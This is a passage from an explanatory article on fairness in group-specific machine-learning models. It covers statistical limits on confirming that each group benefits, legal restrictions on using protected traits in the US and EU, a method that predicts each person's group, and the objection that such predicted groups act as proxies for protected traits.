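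This result is about having very many groups. With two groups and no data at all, the bound is only 29%, so it provides little guidance for a hospital with three cancers. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, derive a tighter bound that allows unequal group sizes and outcomes that are quantities. For accuracy, the average of the two error rates is at least

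$$\frac12\left(1 - \frac{1}{2\sqrt d}\Big[\frac1d\sum_s A^{n_s} - 1\Big]^{1/2}\right),$$

where $n_s$ is now the number of test cases in group $s$. In their formula $A = 1+\varepsilon^2$, which corresponds to two models that differ in correctness on every case. If they differ on a share $q$, the same derivation gives $A = 1+\varepsilon^2/q$.

For the rare cancer alone, with all 100 patients as test cases, $q = 10\%$ and a gain of 2 points, the lower bound on the error rate is 32%. A simple test that reports a gain whenever the measured difference exceeds 1 point is wrong about 38% of the time. For all three cancers together, the bound is negative and so rules out nothing, because the terms for the large groups dominate the sum. An analyst should therefore also calculate the bound for the smallest group separately.

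Cornelis and colleagues tested whether age and race help to predict if an intensive-care stay will exceed three days, using 13,337 test patients. Adding age and race reduced the error by 0.6 points for older white patients and 0.4 for younger white patients, but increased it by 0.3 points for older non-white patients and 2.2 for the 696 younger non-white patients. For a minimum gain of 0.2 points, the lower bound on any statistical test's probability of error exceeds 40%, so no test could reliably confirm that every group benefits.

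Predicting the length of stay in days gave a clearer result, because a squared error carries more information than a right or wrong answer. All four groups gained, and the bound was below 5%. The paper concludes that every group benefits, because the smallest estimated gain, 0.0021, exceeds the chosen minimum of 0.002. But a low bound means only that a reliable test may exist, and the paper's rule can be unreliable. If all four true gains were exactly 0.002, each estimate would fall below the minimum about half the time, and the rule would miss the benefit in about 15 of 16 samples.

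## When group membership is unknown or may not be used

A model with a specific part for each group can make a prediction only if the analyst knows the new person's group, because the coefficients are $w_0 + v_s$. The same goes for a model fitted with the l2,1 penalty, which also has separate coefficients for each group. Sometimes nobody knows the group. A cancer may have spread before doctors can find where it started, and many people decline to state their ethnicity. In other cases, the law restricts the use of the label, and it matters whether the analyst needs the label for training or for prediction:

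| Model | Group label in training | Group label for a new person |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | no | no |
| Pooled, with reweighting or minimax training | yes | no |
| Shared part of a multi-task model | yes | no |
| Separate models, shared plus specific parts, l2,1 | yes | yes |

After an l2,1 fit, the analyst can also keep only the list of selected features and fit a pooled model to them. Suppose 10 of the 50 features in the two-group example matter and the penalty selects exactly those. The pooled model's excess error from noise then falls from 0.05 to 0.01, but the minority's bias of $0.81D$ remains.

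### Rules on using group labels

In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a hiring model counts as such a test, separate thresholds for men and women would break this rule, and separate coefficients probably would too. Employers can also face disparate impact claims over neutral practices that disadvantage one group without good reason. An executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate this liability as far as possible, but the order can't change the 1991 statute.

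For credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April, lets a statistically sound scoring system use age as long as age doesn't count against elderly applicants. The system may not use race, sex or any other protected trait as a variable. The rule also removes disparate-impact liability from the regulation. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August too. Lenders therefore have less legal reason to check how a model affects each group, but they still may not use group-specific models. The CFPB rule may not survive in court. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes the second suit against it, which the National Urban League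 and a Massachusetts association filed on 29 October.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the processing of data on ethnic origin, health and some other traits unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The ban doesn't cover gender or age. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since late July, amended the EU's AI Act to add an exception. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, providers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't do. They must secure the data, limit its re-use and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The exception therefore suits training and testing, but not a model that needs the ethnicity of every new person.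 A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still pending on 1 July, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

Using group membership is more accepted in medicine. Wang and colleagues note that a health care model that treats groups differently can be legal and ethical if doing so makes its predictions more accurate. Using the type of cancer, as in the hospital example, is uncontroversial. Using race is more contested than using sex. In 2013, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association published separate equations for the risk of heart attack and stroke in Black women, white women, Black men and white men. The Heart Association's 2023 equations, called PREVENT, are still separate for women and men but leave out race. In 2021, kidney specialists removed race from the standard US formula for kidney function but kept age and sex. The old formula raised the estimate by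 16% for Black patients, which made their kidneys look healthier and could delay their treatment.

### Predicting the group from the other features

Oneto and colleagues propose a way to use group-specific models without knowing a new person's group:

1. Train a classifier $g$ that predicts the group from the other features. They used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and weighted its errors differently by group.
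2. Replace every recorded group in the training data with the prediction $g(x)$, and train the multi-task model on these predicted groups with a fairness constraint.
3. For a new person, compute $g(x)$ and use that group's coefficients, so the score is $h(x) = w_{g(x)} \cdot x$.

The constraint aims for equalised odds, meaning that among people with the same true outcome, the model makes positive predictions at the same rate in every group. These rates are hard to optimise directly, so training makes the average score equal across groups for people with the same outcome. To measure the remaining gap, Oneto and colleagues add up how far each group's rate is from the average of the groups' rates. With two groups, this sum is the difference between their rates. They compute this gap for each of the two outcomes and average the results.

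The table shows their results on the Adult income data, with the fairness constraint in every model. Accuracy is in percent, averaged over groups.

| Model | Needs the new person's group | Accuracy, gender | Gap, gender | Accuracy, race | Gap, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group models, recorded group | yes | 88.3 | 0.03 | 90.6 | 0.03 |
| Group models, predicted group | no | 87.6 | 0.01 | 89.4 | 0.01 |
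| Shared part of the multi-task model | no | 82.0 | 0.06 | 82.8 | 0.01 |
| Pooled | no | 75.7 | 0.03 | 75.4 | 0.02 |

Using the predicted group reduced the gap from 0.03 to 0.01 and lowered accuracy by about one point, though the paper describes accuracy as preserved. On the COMPAS data grouped by gender, the gap fell from 0.06 to 0.01 and accuracy from 82.1% to 81.3%.

These accuracies come from the same experiments as the implausibly high multi-task scores by group, and the gaps for race are also too small to believe. The standard test file has only about 20 high earners in each of the two smallest racial groups, so even a fair model would typically show a gap of roughly 0.1 by chance. A gap of 0.01 between men and women is possible because both groups are large.

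#### Errors in the predicted group

The random forest predicted gender correctly for about 88% of people. One Adult feature, "relationship", includes the values "Husband" and "Wife", which reveal the gender of about 45% of people in the data. The forest also assigned about 1.1% of people to the racial group "Other", and more than a third of those people were White. The model for a small predicted group therefore learns partly from members of the majority.

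Group prediction was worst near the decision boundary. For people within 0.1 of the boundary, the forest predicted gender with 75.4% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for everyone, and race with 69.9% accuracy, compared with 84.7%. Oneto and colleagues suggest that this lower accuracy explains the improvement in fairness, because it makes the choice of model partly random for these people. They didn't test this explanation, and a classifier that is right three times out of four is far from random. People near the boundary are also the most likely to get a different decision if the forest assigns them to the wrong group.

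The method depends on how well the other features predict the group. In the two-group example, the features have the same distribution in both groups, so $g$ cannot predict group membership from them. The models trained on predicted groups would all be noisy versions of the pooled model, and at $D = 1$ the minority's excess error would stay near 0.87 or above. Separate models help most when groups have similar features but different outcomes, as Wang and colleagues showed, but that is also when the group is hardest to predict.

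An analyst could also avoid committing to one group. If $w_s$ are the groups' true coefficients and $P(s \mid x)$ is the probability that a person with features $x$ belongs to group $s$, the best prediction from the features alone under squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\; w_s \cdot x.$$

Suppose a patient's cancer has spread and tests suggest a 70% chance that it started in the lung. If gene A has a coefficient of 0.6 in lung cancer and 0 in other cancers, its weighted average coefficient for this patient is 0.42. Assigning the patient to the most likely group would give a coefficient of 0.6, which would be wrong 30% of the time. The weighted average also avoids sudden jumps when the probabilities change slightly. Oneto and colleagues say that their method gives similar predictions to people with similar features, but $g$ can assign two nearly identical people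 to different groups.

### The proxy objection

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, criticise methods that use the group in training but not in the finished model. If the other features determine the group, so that $s = g(x)$, an analyst can rewrite any rule $f(x, s)$ as $f(x, g(x))$. The new rule gives everyone the same result without using the recorded group, and Lipton and colleagues consider it no less legally suspect. Oneto and colleagues' method has the same form, except that its $g$ sometimes predicts the wrong group.

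When the features reveal the group only partly, such methods can also treat people within a group arbitrarily. Lipton and colleagues simulated an employer that chose among 2,000 job candidates by work experience alone. Men averaged about 11 years of experience and women about 5, and women had longer hair. A model trained to equalise hiring rates without seeing gender learned to favour long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the employer would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with too little experience.

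They found the same effect in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science, after changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections to simulate discrimination. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.59). Even so, the fairness method changed 43 test decisions from admission to rejection, five of them for women whose other features resembled those of men.

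Lipton and colleagues argue for openly using group membership to set a separate threshold for each group. This preserves the ranking within each group, and they proved that it is the most accurate way to reach a given balance of positive predictions between groups. On the Adult data, group thresholds gave women positive predictions at 53% of the men's rate, compared with 29% for the method that hides gender, at the same accuracy. The proof assumes that the analyst knows the true probabilities, which is a strong assumption for a small group. It also doesn't directly cover equal opportunity, the half of equalised odds that requires equal rates of positive predictions among people with a positive outcome.

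Later studies support the claim that models reconstruct group membership. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) found that neural networks trained to give groups equal rates of positive predictions separate people by the protected trait in their last layer, even when the trait isn't an input. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) found that a classifier could still predict the sensitive trait in the Adult data from the features left after removing the sensitive ones and those most correlated with them.

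Defenders have several replies. Oneto and colleagues stress that two people with the same features always get the same prediction, regardless of group. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) accepts much of the criticism but points out that the trait may be unavailable or legally off limits at prediction time, so a model without it may be the only option. This doesn't help a short-haired woman with 12 years of experience, but it does mean that separate thresholds aren't an alternative.

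*On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) argues that using a protected trait in a model isn't automatically disparate treatment under US law, because disparate treatment depends on intent to discriminate and an algorithm has no intentions. If this is right, it weakens the case against using predicted group membership, but also the reason for withholding actual membership.

A good motive may not be enough, however. The same paper discusses *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which a city discarded a promotion exam because its results were racially uneven. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. In lending, the CFPB rule still prohibits neutral criteria that are proxies for a protected trait if someone designed or applied them to favor or disadvantage people based on that trait.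 A classifier trained to stand in for race and choose an applicant's credit model looks very much like such a proxy, even if the lender wants to help the smaller groups.

### Keeping only the shared part

An analyst can also use the groups in training, then discard the group-specific parts and use the shared vector for everyone. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) notes that lawyers may find it more acceptable to use a protected trait only in training because the model looks race-neutral, although it can still work like disparate treatment. The weight $\theta$ in Oneto and colleagues' objective supports this approach by encouraging the shared vector to predict well by itself.

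In their experiments, the shared vector was much less accurate than the group models that use the recorded group. With the fairness constraint, it was 6.3 points less accurate on the Adult data grouped by gender, 7.8 points on Adult grouped by race, and 6.4 points on COMPAS grouped by gender. On Adult, it was still 6 to 7 points more accurate than the pooled model with the constraint, and 3 to 4 points more accurate when neither had a constraint.

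The gain over pooling is hard to explain. Both models use a single linear vector and give every group equal weight. Joint training could help by reducing overfitting, but with more than 30,000 people and about 100 coefficients, there is little overfitting to reduce. Joint training is also subject to the $D/4$ limit that applies to any single vector.

Joint training produces both a model for each group and a shared vector, so where the law allows it, an organisation could use the group's model for people who choose to report their group and the shared vector for everyone else. People would have a reason to report their group only if the preference guarantees hold.

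All these methods need group labels in the training data. *Transferring Fairness using Multi-Task Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (Aguirre and Dredze, 2023) considers the case where only a related task has them. For example, a hospital might not know patients' gender in the clinical notes it uses to predict deaths, but have gender labels for another set of notes used to predict diagnoses. Aguirre and Dredze train one network on both tasks, with a shared language model and a separate output layer for each task. They penalise violations of equalised odds only on the task with group labels, but the penalty also changes the shared layers, and they report that the other task's predictions become fairer too. Because the tasks are different prediction problems rather than different groups, the network has no group-specific part and doesn't need to know a new person's group.
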